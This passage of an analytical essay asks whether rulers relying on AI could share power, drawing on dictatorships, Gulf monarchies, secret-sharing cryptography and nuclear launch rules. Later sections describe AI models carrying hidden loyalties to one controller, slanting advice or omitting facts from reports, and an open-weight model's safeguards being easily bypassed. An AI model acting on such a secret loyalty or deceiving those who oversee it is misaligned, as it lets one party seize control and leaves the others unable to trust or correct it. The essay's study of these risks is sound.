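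Leaders know about this danger. Stalin had two of Beria's predecessors, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, shot. Other dictators set several forces to watch one another. Hale describes how Nasser's regime in Egypt and the Baath Party regimes in Syria and Iraq divided their militaries into mutually suspicious parts and strengthened paramilitary forces to counter the regular army. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that such measures give rulers time but that the risk of a coup remains high.

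A leader might try to do without a security chief by having an AI system report to him alone. He would still depend on the people who built it and could change what it reported. Using several competing systems would make it harder for one person to deceive him, but each would need someone in charge, and those people could become rivals too.

### What China's purges show

China is carrying out an unusually large purge of commanders and has some experience using AI to watch officials. In 2019 the *South China Morning Post* reported on a system called Zero Trust, which compared government databases to find signs of corruption, such as unexplained property transfers. It had caught more than 8,700 officials since 2012. But it operated in only about 30 counties and cities, and some of them had switched it off. The researchers involved said officials were uncomfortable with it. This suggests that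 officials can resist monitoring when the decision is theirs, though they would have less choice if the order came from the top.

In 2022, a research centre in the Chinese city of Hefei went further. It claimed that it could use facial expressions and brain waves to measure how party members responded to political education, but soon deleted the announcement. The claim is evidence of interest in the kind of brain scan that Caplan described, but not evidence that the scan worked. Neither system is known to have uncovered a plot, and it is easier to catch an official who hides his ownership of a flat than to tell a disloyal general from a merely discontented one.

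The military purge has reached almost everyone directly below Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, the body that commands China's armed forces. In October 2025 the Communist Party expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen, and Miao Hua, who had overseen political loyalty in the armed forces. The News International's *China removes top generals from Military Commission* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the government ordered an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of General Liu Zhenli. Both formally lost their seats on the state commission in August. That left Xi and one other active member out of seven, according to AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026). Mann (2026) reported in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* that the party expelled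 33 people on 29 October and that the other five seats were still empty in early November.

The other remaining member is General Zhang Shengmin, a former political commissar who has led the purges. In November he joined the Politburo, the party's top political body, according to *China's Military Purges Accelerate* (Wright, 2026). This puts the man who investigates the generals among the country's rulers, the position from which earlier security chiefs became dangerous. There is no sign that he has challenged Xi, and he lacks the armed ministry that Beria had.

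People can read the purge as a sign of strength or fear. Xi removed his second-in-command on the commission, and many others, without visible resistance. That is good evidence that he is an established autocrat or close to becoming one.

The evidence of fear is more indirect. *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that when China announced the removal of two top generals on 21 September, the allegations included disloyalty as well as corruption. But a charge of disloyalty does not prove that anyone was plotting, since the party both brings the charge and judges it. Stronger evidence is that Xi had promoted several of the purged generals himself, which suggests that choosing his own commanders had not made him trust them. He has also accepted disruption in the command. In August many senior posts still appeared to have only acting or unconfirmed holders, according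 to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026).

In Baker and colleagues' data, governments that had done more to protect themselves against coups were, if anything, weaker when a coup came. This gives some support to the idea that governments take more precautions when they are threatened, but the estimate is imprecise and concerns how rulers organise their armies, not purges.

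A strong leader may still be afraid, and may attack potential rivals while they are too weak to resist so that he doesn't face them later. Xi may also simply want a less corrupt army. The purge is therefore much better evidence of his power over his generals than of his fear of them. Fear will look like a stronger explanation if he keeps replacing the men he has just appointed, and a weaker one if he fills the empty seats with commanders who have their own followings and leaves them in place.

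## Ruling families and committees that shared power

The ruling families of the Arab Gulf states are among the best evidence that a small elite can share power for decades. Since the 1960s, princes in these families have deposed several kings and emirs, and the families have kept their thrones each time. Xi Jinping's generals, by contrast, could not stop him from removing them one after another.

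### Relatives in the ministries

In *All in the Family* (1999), the political scientist Michael Herb argues that most Gulf monarchies survived because the ruling families divided up the state among their members. The ruler's relatives hold the most important posts, such as prime minister and the ministers of defence, the interior and foreign affairs, and the family settles major questions by consensus. Political scientists call this a dynastic monarchy. In a linchpin monarchy, such as Jordan or Morocco, the king keeps most of his relatives out of government and balances the army, parliament and other groups against one another.

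Herb argues that dividing the ministries among relatives protects a ruling family in two ways. Officers who capture the king still don't control the state, because his brothers and cousins command police, troops and money. These relatives can also replace a ruler who is ruining the family without needing outside help.

Princes still compete for the throne. Herb thinks they seldom fight to the end because, much like Singh's officers, they hurry to join whoever seems likely to win, and the winner rewards them with posts. The losers often get posts too. According to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf states, rulers began to treat their relatives as allies, rather than potentially deadly rivals, only when the modern state gave rulers enough jobs to hand out. In Kuwait, Mubarak al-Sabah took power in 1896 by killing two of his brothers. In the country's first cabinet, formed in 1962, his family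 held most of the seats.

In Saudi Arabia, the princes' shares of power included armed forces. From the early 1960s, Prince Sultan ran the defence ministry for almost fifty years while his half-brother Abdullah commanded the separate National Guard. Another brother, Nayef, took over the interior ministry in 1975. A king could not easily have dismissed any of them, which made them co-rulers.

Relatives had much less power in the monarchies that fell in Egypt, Iraq and Libya:

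| Country | The ruler's relatives | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | Held the main ministries | The family still rules |
| Saudi Arabia | Held the main ministries, the National Guard and many governorships | The family still rules |
| Egypt | The constitution barred them from the cabinet | Army officers forced out King Farouk in 1952 |
| Iraq | An uncle served as regent until 1953, but few others had a role | Officers killed King Faisal II in 1958 and declared a republic |
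| Libya | The law barred them from political posts | Junior officers took over in 1969 while King Idris was abroad |

After a young relative of the queen murdered King Idris's closest adviser in 1954, the king stripped most of the royal family of their titles and privileges. This protected him from his relatives, but it also left few people in the government who would lose everything if the monarchy fell.

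Bank, Richter and Sunik (2013), in *Long-Term Monarchical Survival in the Middle East*, tested Herb's explanation alongside several others on 13 monarchies between 1945 and 2012. They split each country's history into periods, mostly by reign, and graded each period from 0 to 1 on factors such as oil income and family participation. A country scored 0 for family participation if the law kept relatives out of office, and 1 if relatives sat in most of the main state institutions. The method could explain the fall of four of the five monarchies that collapsed: Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Iran. In all four, the ruler's family had little part in government and people had protested against it. But Jordan and Morocco survived without family rule, so it was not necessary for survival.

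### Families that removed their rulers

King Saud of Saudi Arabia came to the throne in 1953 and ran up large debts. In 1958 senior princes made him hand most of the government to his half-brother Faisal. Saud took it back two years later and gave important posts to his own sons. This alarmed his brothers, who might otherwise have received those posts. When he demanded his full powers again in the winter of 1963–64, Faisal's allies controlled both the army and the National Guard. The family and the senior religious scholars transferred the king's powers to Faisal in March 1964 and deposed Saud in November.

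Saud was a contested ruler in Svolik's sense. He tried the kind of power grab that made Stalin dominant, but his brothers noticed in time and had troops of their own. The family also coped when a nephew assassinated Faisal in 1975, and Faisal's half-brother Khalid became king the same day.

In Qatar, Hamad, the crown prince and defence minister, took power in June 1995 while his father, Khalifa, was in Switzerland. Senior relatives quickly pledged allegiance to Hamad, and a countercoup by Khalifa's supporters failed the next year. Khalifa himself had ousted a cousin in 1972. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) counted four Qatari emirs since independence, of whom two were overthrown and one stepped down. Kuwait's ruling family acted more gently in 2006, when it replaced a new emir who was too ill to rule.

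Oman fits the theory less well and is better evidence of what a foreign protector can do than of power-sharing among relatives. Qaboos bin Said overthrew his father, Sultan Said, in July 1970 with the help of British officers in the sultan's forces, not a family council. He then kept the premiership, defence and foreign affairs for himself. Bank and colleagues likewise find that Oman's monarchy survived in a different way from the family-run monarchies.

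Saud, Said and Khalifa all lost office and went into exile, but none was killed. This suggests that the loser of a fight at the top doesn't have to lose everything. The new rulers still needed the support of the rest of the family, and killing a former ruler would have frightened those relatives.

### Mohammed bin Salman and the Saudi princes

Later events in Saudi Arabia were a harder test of Herb's theory. When Salman became king in January 2015, he made his son Mohammed defence minister. That April he replaced the crown prince, his half-brother Muqrin, with a nephew, Mohammed bin Nayef, who ran the interior ministry. In June 2017 Salman removed the nephew and made his own son crown prince. The following month he moved domestic intelligence and counterterrorism from the interior ministry to an agency that reported to him. In November he dismissed Prince Mutaib, Abdullah's son, as head of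 the National Guard, and the authorities detained Mutaib in a Riyadh hotel along with other princes and businessmen.

One branch of the family had brought all the armed forces under its control in less than three years. In March 2020 the authorities detained Mohammed bin Nayef and one of the king's brothers. Mohammed bin Salman became prime minister in 2022. At the start of 2026 he was still prime minister and crown prince, his father was 90, and no relative had openly challenged him.

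Princes still run the defence ministry, the interior ministry and the National Guard, but the new men are mostly younger and owe their posts to the king and his son. In the terms used earlier, the family replaced co-rulers with agents. AGSI sees a milder version of this elsewhere in the Gulf. There are now too few good posts there for the growing number of ambitious royals, and rulers have given some of the most important ministries to people from outside the family.

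The case counts against any claim that a ruling family can always restrain its leader. It fits Svolik's theory better, since Salman and his son removed their rivals one at a time, as Stalin had. The deaths of Sultan, Nayef and Abdullah between 2011 and 2015 also helped them, because their sons had less standing in the family than their fathers had. The other half of Herb's theory is that a ruler who shuts out his relatives becomes easier for outsiders to overthrow. Saudi Arabia has not yet had a real test of this, but a crisis after the king's death would be one.

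### An agreed heir

A family can also reduce fighting by settling in advance who will rule next. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014) explain in *Delivering Stability* why this is difficult. If a ruler names no heir, his supporters don't know who will reward them after his death, and they may start preparing for a struggle. If he names one, that heir stands to gain from his death. Primogeniture, under which the eldest son inherits, helps with both problems, because everyone knows who is next and the heir is usually young enough to wait.

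They tested this on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. The alternatives to primogeniture were election, usually by nobles choosing within a royal family, and succession by the ruler's next brother:

| | Eldest son | Election | Next brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed by domestic rivals | 16% | 49% | 57% |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
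| Average age gap between ruler and successor | 22 years | 15 years | 10 years |

Depositions here include murders and deaths in civil wars. Dividing the share of rulers deposed by the average reign gives roughly 0.7 depositions per hundred years of rule under primogeniture, 4 under election and 6 under succession by brothers. The gap could arise because only secure kings were able to introduce primogeniture, so Kokkonen and Sundell compared different periods within the same state. The risk was still about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election. Rulers in states with parliaments faced about half the risk of deposition of those in states without them, but this difference disappeared in comparisons within the same state.

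Later work supports the same conclusion. *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* describes a study of 27 European monarchies in which primogeniture was associated with fewer coups and fewer civil wars over the succession.

Kokkonen and Sundell find a similar pattern in modern monarchies, though the numbers are small. In Abu Dhabi, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which they class as choosing a ruler from within the family, relatives had deposed or murdered ten of 29 rulers by 2010. In Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco, which they class as practising primogeniture, relatives had removed none of 11. But the Asan Institute's *Succession Challenges in the Arab Gulf Monarchies* (2015) lists Qatar, along with Bahrain, among the countries where sons succeed fathers. Moving Qatar to the second group would change the figures to eight of 24 and two of 16. One of those two removals would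 be by Hamad, the eldest son, who was 43 when he deposed his father instead of waiting to succeed him.

Primogeniture protects the ruler from his relatives, but it doesn't protect the family from outsiders. Egypt and Iraq also passed the crown from father to son, but army officers overthrew both monarchies. A comparison of only surviving monarchies leaves out these cases.

The age gap between ruler and heir might not protect rulers who have advanced AI. A prince of 25 may be content to wait to succeed a father of 47, but he would have little reason to wait if medicine had stopped the ruler from ageing.

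### What councils and parties can do

Most ruling groups are not families and have to share power through other institutions. In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (2013), Carles Boix and Milan Svolik argue that councils, parties and legislatures help a dictator and his allies do this because regular meetings and shared information make it harder for the leader to cheat his allies without their noticing.

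Suppose a leader owes his allies half of the country's oil revenue, which is 100 in a good year and 40 in a bad one, and one year in four is bad. If the allies cannot see the accounts, he can claim every year that times are bad, pay them 20 and keep 80 in a good year. They could rebel whenever they received only 20, but then they would rebel against even an honest leader one year in four. If a council reviews the accounts, the allies can accept 20 in a bad year and rebel only when he has cheated them. The leader also gains, because he no longer risks a coup over a misunderstanding.

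The arrangement works only while the allies could win against the leader. If their chance of success fell from 60 percent to 5 percent, the leader could show them accurate accounts, pay them 20 in a good year and expect them to accept it. Boix and Svolik conclude that institutions become ineffective or break down when the balance of power within the ruling group shifts too far towards the leader. They find that dictators with such institutions tend to last longer, although the dictators who can safely have them may be the ones who were already secure.

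Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, examines a different weakness, which is that a leader can gain by breaking his promises to potential rivals. In her model, a potential rival chooses between building an underground organisation and working within the regime. If he works within it, he becomes harmless, and the leader then saves money by withholding the promised reward. A seat in the legislature doesn't solve this, since the leader can ignore him or take the seat away. Magaloni's solution is a party that controls appointments and that members expect to last. Someone who loses out this year may then stay loyal in the hope of a better post later.

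A leader who can overrule the party on appointments can still break this promise. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a leader only when they give other elites access to the state, and so the means to challenge him. Paine emphasises that sharing power this way also makes those elites more dangerous to the leader.

### China's committee and Argentina's junta

China's Communist Party governed through a similar system after Mao. Deng Xiaoping and other veterans had suffered under Mao's one-man rule and wanted to prevent a repeat. The 1982 constitution limited the president to two consecutive terms. The party's most powerful posts, general secretary and chairman of the military commission, never had a term limit, but by the early 2000s custom required leaders aged 68 or over to retire at a party congress. Each member of the Politburo's Standing Committee supervised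 a separate area. Jiang Zemin handed over the party leadership to Hu Jintao in 2002, and Hu handed it over to Xi Jinping in 2012.

The system was never as equal as it looked. Deng remained the most powerful person in the country without holding the top party or state office, and veterans outside the Standing Committee helped bring down two general secretaries in the 1980s. The threat from these veterans, who had followers in the army and the party, helped restrain the leaders, but most of the veterans had died by 2012.

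Xi's anti-corruption campaign then reached people whom custom had protected. In 2015 a court sentenced Zhou Yongkang, a former member of the Standing Committee who had overseen the police and courts, to life in prison. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the presidential term limit by 2,958 votes to two. At the party congress of 2022, Xi stayed on at 69 while Premier Li Keqiang retired from the leadership at 67. Egorov and Sonin (2024) write that the government had eliminated restrictions on the paramount leader's power.

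Xi made these changes openly. The party published the proposal to end the term limit two weeks before the vote, and every member of the Politburo could count the years to 68. So their failure to resist was not due to a lack of information. Boix and Svolik's theory suggests that they could no longer punish him, and the later purge of the military command fits this. But many senior officials may instead have wanted a stronger leader at first, because they blamed collective rule for corruption and delay. In that case they gave up some of their power willingly and found out too late that they could not get it back.

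Argentina's military junta had the opposite weakness. After the coup of March 1976, the commanders of the army, navy and air force divided government posts roughly into thirds, and the junta could appoint and dismiss the president. General Roberto Viola became president in March 1981, and the army commander, Leopoldo Galtieri, replaced him that December. Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands, and his fellow generals removed him days after Britain won the war in June 1982. The navy and air force left the junta in protest when the army chose his successor on its own. Elected civilians took over in December 1983.

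Argentina's junta prevented anyone from becoming an established autocrat, but it lasted less than eight years. The immediate reasons were the lost war and a failing economy. The officers also had less reason to hold the regime together, because they could return to their barracks and hope to keep their careers. Saudi princes had no such career outside the monarchy, and Chinese officials had none outside the party. If the co-rulers of an automated state had no other source of power, they would be in the princes' position and would have more reason than the Argentine officers to preserve the arrangement.

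### Oil, foreign armies and missing failures

The Gulf families may owe their survival more to money and allies than to sharing power. Herb (2012) replies in *Monarchism matters* that oil did not save Muammar Gaddafi from a rebellion in Libya in 2011, while the kings of Morocco and Jordan survived that year without it. Three of the four collapsed monarchies that Bank and colleagues could explain also had large oil revenues. Oil was not enough by itself, but it could still have been essential to family rule, because every lasting dynastic monarchy in Bank and colleagues' study was rich in oil and could afford to keep its princes content.

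North Yemen came closest to being a family-run monarchy without oil. Its imams, who were both kings and religious leaders, appointed sons and brothers to govern provinces and run ministries. Imam Ahmad had two of his brothers executed after a coup attempt in 1955. Officers overthrew his son in September 1962, a week after he inherited the throne. Herb leaves the case out because Egypt sent thousands of troops to support the new republic. That is reasonable, but it removes the one case that could show whether ruling families without oil wealth can share power too.

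Foreign protection is harder to dismiss. The Atlantic Council's *How Monarchies End* (2023) counts the eight Arab monarchies among the strongest American allies in the region. In 1991 a US-led coalition restored Kuwait's ruling family after Iraq drove it out. FPRI's *Understanding the Resilience of Monarchy During the Arab Spring* (2012) notes that troops from neighbouring Gulf states reinforced Bahrain's security forces against the 2011 uprising. Bank and colleagues find that American military aid mattered little in the Gulf, but they measure it in dollars per person, and rich monarchies tend to buy weapons and host bases instead of receiving aid.

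These advantages better explain why outsiders failed to overthrow the families than why the princes did not destroy one another. They also make the Gulf more relevant to automation, because rulers who live on oil and have foreign protectors depend less on their subjects' taxes and obedience than most rulers do. Yet they kept deposing one another, which supports the view that rivalry survives when rulers need the population less.

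Herb's selection of cases is a further problem. A review of his book, *Michael Herb, All in the Family* (2001), notes that he compared eight successful monarchies with five that failed. But he left out families that destroyed themselves earlier. Relatives murdered several rulers of the Rashid family of northern Arabia before the Saudis conquered it in 1921. An earlier Saudi state had also collapsed in the nineteenth century after brothers fought over the succession. According to Kokkonen and Sundell, the founder of modern Saudi Arabia feared that this would happen again.

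### What princes had that controllers of an AI system might lack

Full automation would make one of the two protections in Herb's theory unnecessary, because a ruling group whose machines obeyed it would not need cousins in the ministries to guard against rebellious officers. The other protection, the ability to replace a bad leader without destroying the group, would still matter, but it depended on things that the controllers of an AI system might not have.

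In ruling families, kinship gave even the winner of a power struggle some reason to treat the losers well. A prince whom the king dismissed was still a prince, and his brothers and sons might later want revenge or be useful as allies. An executive or minister who lost his access to an AI system might have no such standing. But co-rulers could also be relatives, and some dictators have already filled their governments with family members.

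Separate ministries mattered more. Faisal's allies could stop Saud in 1964 because they commanded forces that did not take the king's orders. When Salman and his son set out to bring such forces under one branch of the family, they had to take them over one by one, which gave their relatives nearly three years to object. If the army, the National Guard and the police had all run on a single AI system, one change to the list of people authorized to command it could have put all three under that branch at once.

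## Whether control over AI systems can be divided

Saudi princes with their own forces once restrained one another. Co-rulers who relied on AI could do the same only if they could control separate parts of the system, and if a part remained useful to a ruler who had quarrelled with the others.

### The parts of an AI system

A large AI model runs on specialised chips in data centres, which need a lot of electricity. The model is a file of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, which also determines which instructions the model follows and whose orders come first. Somebody then decides who may use the model.

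| Part | Could co-rulers hold separate shares? | Is a share useful alone? | Can a holder copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Yes, site by site | Yes, with electricity and a model to run | No |
| Power supply | Yes, plant by plant | Mainly for shutting systems down | No |
| Weights | Yes, as full copies or as parts of a key to an encrypted file | A full copy is, if its holder has chips; part of a key is not | Yes, exactly |
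| Training | Not within one training run, though each ruler could train his own model | Yes, but fewer chips usually mean a weaker model | Only the resulting weights |
| Instructions the model learns to follow | Yes, if they require several people's consent | No | Yes, but a copy of the text gives no control |
| Permission to use the model | Yes, person by person | Yes, until someone cancels it | A password, yes, but an administrator can cancel it |

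Control of the power supply is useful mainly as a threat. A co-ruler who held the power stations could shut down the data centres but not control what they did, and backup generators might give the other rulers hours or days to retake the stations. But if those rulers relied on machines to suppress the population, even a short blackout might frighten them into a deal.

A data centre is the closest equivalent to a prince's regiment, because a co-ruler who held one could use it to run his own drones and guards. But he would need administrator access to do this, since whoever has that access decides what the chips run, often from far away. If he held the building without it, he could only switch the chips off.

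Training is the hardest part to share. Several rulers can pay for one training run and send observers, but the run produces one model. If five rulers divided the chips equally and trained five models, any two who pooled their chips could get ahead of the other three.

### Copyable weights and scarce chips

Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. If each takes up one byte, the model fits on a portable hard drive. Forethought points out in *AGI and Lock-in* that digital error correction can preserve information almost indefinitely without loss, so a copy would be as good as the original. A co-ruler who kept a copy could therefore still have the model after losing every office he held.

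He would also need chips to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. The company planned to give the weights away that same month, but it could not serve more customers without more computing capacity.

A co-ruler's share of the chips also shrinks unless he keeps getting new ones. The amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. If the total grows at the same rate, a co-ruler who starts with half the chips and receives no more would hold 20 percent after one year and 8 percent after two. A leader who controlled purchases could therefore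 win without taking any chips from anyone.

### Splitting a key

Co-rulers who shared one system could instead require several people to approve its use. Shamir (1979) showed in *How to Share a Secret* how to divide a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, into *n* shares so that any *k* of them (the threshold) recover it and *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it.

Ordinary locks can do this too, but they soon become impractical as the group grows. For five rulers and a threshold of three, a cabinet would need ten locks, one for each possible pair of rulers. Each ruler would carry keys to the six locks assigned to pairs that did not include him. Shamir cites a puzzle about eleven scientists and a threshold of six, which takes 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist.

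Shamir's method uses points on a curve. Suppose the secret is 7. A dealer picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and forms the equation *q*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². The five holders each receive one of the values at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The secret is the value at *x* = 0. Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can recover the secret. The first three would calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7. Two holders cannot do this, because every possible secret fits some curve through their two points. Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, so that two holders' points leave every possible secret equally likely.

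The dealer in this example knows the secret, and any machine that reassembles it has a copy. In Shamir's own example, a company's cheques need three executives' approval, and a device rebuilds the signing key for each cheque and then destroys it. An executive who altered the device to keep the key could then sign cheques alone. Cryptographers have since found ways to create shares without a dealer and to approve an order without assembling the key, but the rulers would still have to trust the machines that carried out these steps.

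The choice of threshold is a political one. The table assumes five holders, each with a 5 percent chance in a given year of dying or otherwise losing the ability to approve anything:

| Threshold | Holders whom the rest can shut out | Refusals needed to freeze the system | Chance in a year that too few holders remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | Under 0.001% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.1% |
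| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 23% |

With five holders and a threshold of three, nobody can act alone, but any three can shut out the other two. The three can create a new set of shares for the same secret and destroy their old ones. The other two then have only two old shares, one fewer than they need, and old shares do not combine with new ones. The mathematics therefore does not prevent the kind of expulsion that the coalition model predicts.

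If all five holders must agree, each has a veto, and one death or refusal can freeze the system. Shamir warned that such vetoes could paralyse a group of mutually suspicious people. If the machines stopped during a freeze, every holder could threaten the whole group with the loss of its army. If they kept following their last orders, any holder who liked those orders could block any change to them.

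Holders can also have unequal shares. Suppose the leader has two shares, four co-rulers have one each, and any action requires four. To act, the leader then needs the support of any two co-rulers, and they can act without him only if all four agree. This would suit a leader who wanted protection from a plot by a few co-rulers, and it would also suit co-rulers who didn't want him to act alone.

All these arrangements depend on the holders being free to refuse. Beria's colleagues arrested him at a meeting, and rulers could likewise arrest a colleague who holds a veto and force him to give up his share.

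### Rules for launching nuclear weapons

States have used joint authorization for decades to control nuclear weapons, though mostly to restrain subordinates. In the United States, two officers in an underground launch centre must turn their keys together to launch land-based missiles, which protects the president against a rogue officer. Each squadron of fifty missiles has five such centres, and commands from two are enough, so the squadron could still launch if an attack destroyed three. But the president alone can give the order, and no minister or general has a legal veto, so the two-officer rule does not restrain the president.

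A closer parallel to divided control among rulers comes from Britain, which hosted American-made Thor missiles from the late 1950s to 1963. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead. Each government had a veto because the other could not overrule its officer. Either could have seized the other's key by force, but only by attacking an ally.

The Soviet Union had divided control over its nuclear weapons when its leadership split in August 1991. The president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each had a briefcase linked to the nuclear command system. The plotters, who included the defence minister, isolated President Gorbachev at his holiday home and cut his communications, and his briefcase stopped working. Writers disagree about whether a launch would have been possible without him. The plotters did not have to break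 any code to disable his briefcase, because they controlled the lines it depended on. A co-ruler's veto over an AI system could fail in the same way if somebody else ran the network.

Nuclear rules are also easier to apply because a launch is a single, rare act. An automated state would issue millions of orders a day, and five rulers could not approve each one. They could require joint approval for only a few decisions, such as retraining the model, changing who may command it or using force against a member of the group. Someone would have to decide which orders fell into those categories, and that person could gain much of the power the rule was meant to divide.

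### What a shared key cannot settle

Unlike a warhead, which works the same way whoever turns the key, an AI model might favour one of the people who share control of it. Joint authorization determines who can use the model, but not who trained it. If the person in charge of training had given it a secret loyalty, the others could lose their share of control even if they followed every approval rule.

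The model could help one ruler gain power over the others without carrying out a forbidden order. Rulers would consult it constantly for advice, forecasts and reports on one another, and none of this would require three approvals. He would gain power if it gave him slightly better advice or left something out of its reports to the others.

Sharing control of later training might come too late if an earlier model already has a hidden loyalty. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how each generation of models could pass such a loyalty to the next if AI systems build their successors. Co-rulers would then have to trust every model that helped build the one they share. According to the report, researchers have already built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them. These models show that hidden goals are possible, but not that anyone could keep one hidden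 through several generations of testing.

Forethought recommends that democracies' armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no one person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. Co-rulers could adopt the same rules to protect themselves. With several suppliers, one dishonest trainer could not corrupt every system, unless the suppliers had all built on the same compromised model. But separate systems would also give the rulers separate armies to fight with. A single shared system would make open war among them harder but a hidden takeover easier.

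### Anthropic and the US government

Companies and governments currently control different parts of the most advanced AI systems. Two disputes in 2026 between the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how each side can use the part it controls.

Anthropic's contracts barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A ruling group would probably want to automate much the same work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) takes the following chronology from the appeals court's opinion. In January, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the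 government exclude a supplier. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

The America First Policy Institute, which backed the Pentagon in its court dispute with Anthropic, said a company embedded in military systems could not expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views on safety.

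The courts have disagreed. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation, and called the record behind the government's actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

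The two judges in the majority had earlier raised the problem of trusting a model that someone else trained. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one judge said Claude might not work as the government wanted, and the other called it a "fundamental black box". The Pentagon was in the position of a co-ruler who is allowed to use a model but did not train it. Even with permission for every use it wanted, it might still not know what the model would do.

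Anthropic could withhold only its own model, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model were tied for first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google close behind. The Pentagon still wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while it switched, which roughly indicates how long Anthropic's control of the model gave it some leverage. A co-ruler's veto would likewise give him little power once the others could replace whatever he controlled.

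The government can also stop people from using a model without seizing its weights or chips. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order did not demand a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*), but Anthropic withdrew the models from all customers to be sure of complying. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

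Anthropic had the weights throughout, but the order kept it from offering the models to customers for more than two weeks. The order worked because the company obeyed it. A co-ruler with a copy of the weights and his own data centre might ignore such an order, and the others would then have to use force.

These disputes are good evidence that different people can hold different parts of an AI system. They are weaker evidence that a ruling group would keep control divided, because Anthropic could sue the government, whereas a dictator's co-rulers have no independent court to turn to.

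### A rival with an older model

An expelled co-ruler might take a copy of the weights with him. If he could not, he could download an open-weight model, whose weights the developer has published. According to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best of these on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so an exile could be even further behind rulers with access to unreleased systems.

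The estimated gap between open-weight and frontier models is somewhat longer for hacking ability, which might matter more to an exile. In October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute compared slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

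Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) describe one case in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In April, Anthropic announced a model that could build sophisticated cyber-attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had similar abilities. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also found GLM-5.3 capable. Epoch's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

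If the rulers' model were only a few months ahead of the one an expelled rival could use, he would therefore be more dangerous than a deposed minister without soldiers. He would need relatively few chips to search for a flaw in the rulers' systems, though far more to run an army or a country. The rulers could use their better model to find and repair flaws first, but they would have only those few months to do it. They might therefore try harder to keep a discontented colleague in the group, or kill him rather than let him leave.

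A gap of three months would matter much more if progress sped up. The gap depends on developers outside the ruling group continuing to publish their models. A group that ruled one country could not stop foreign companies from publishing theirs, but a world government might be able to.

An exile who wanted to do more than hack would need a foreign host with spare computing capacity, and there may be few of those. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The obvious host for an exile from one of those countries would be the other.

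## Leadership fights inside AI companies

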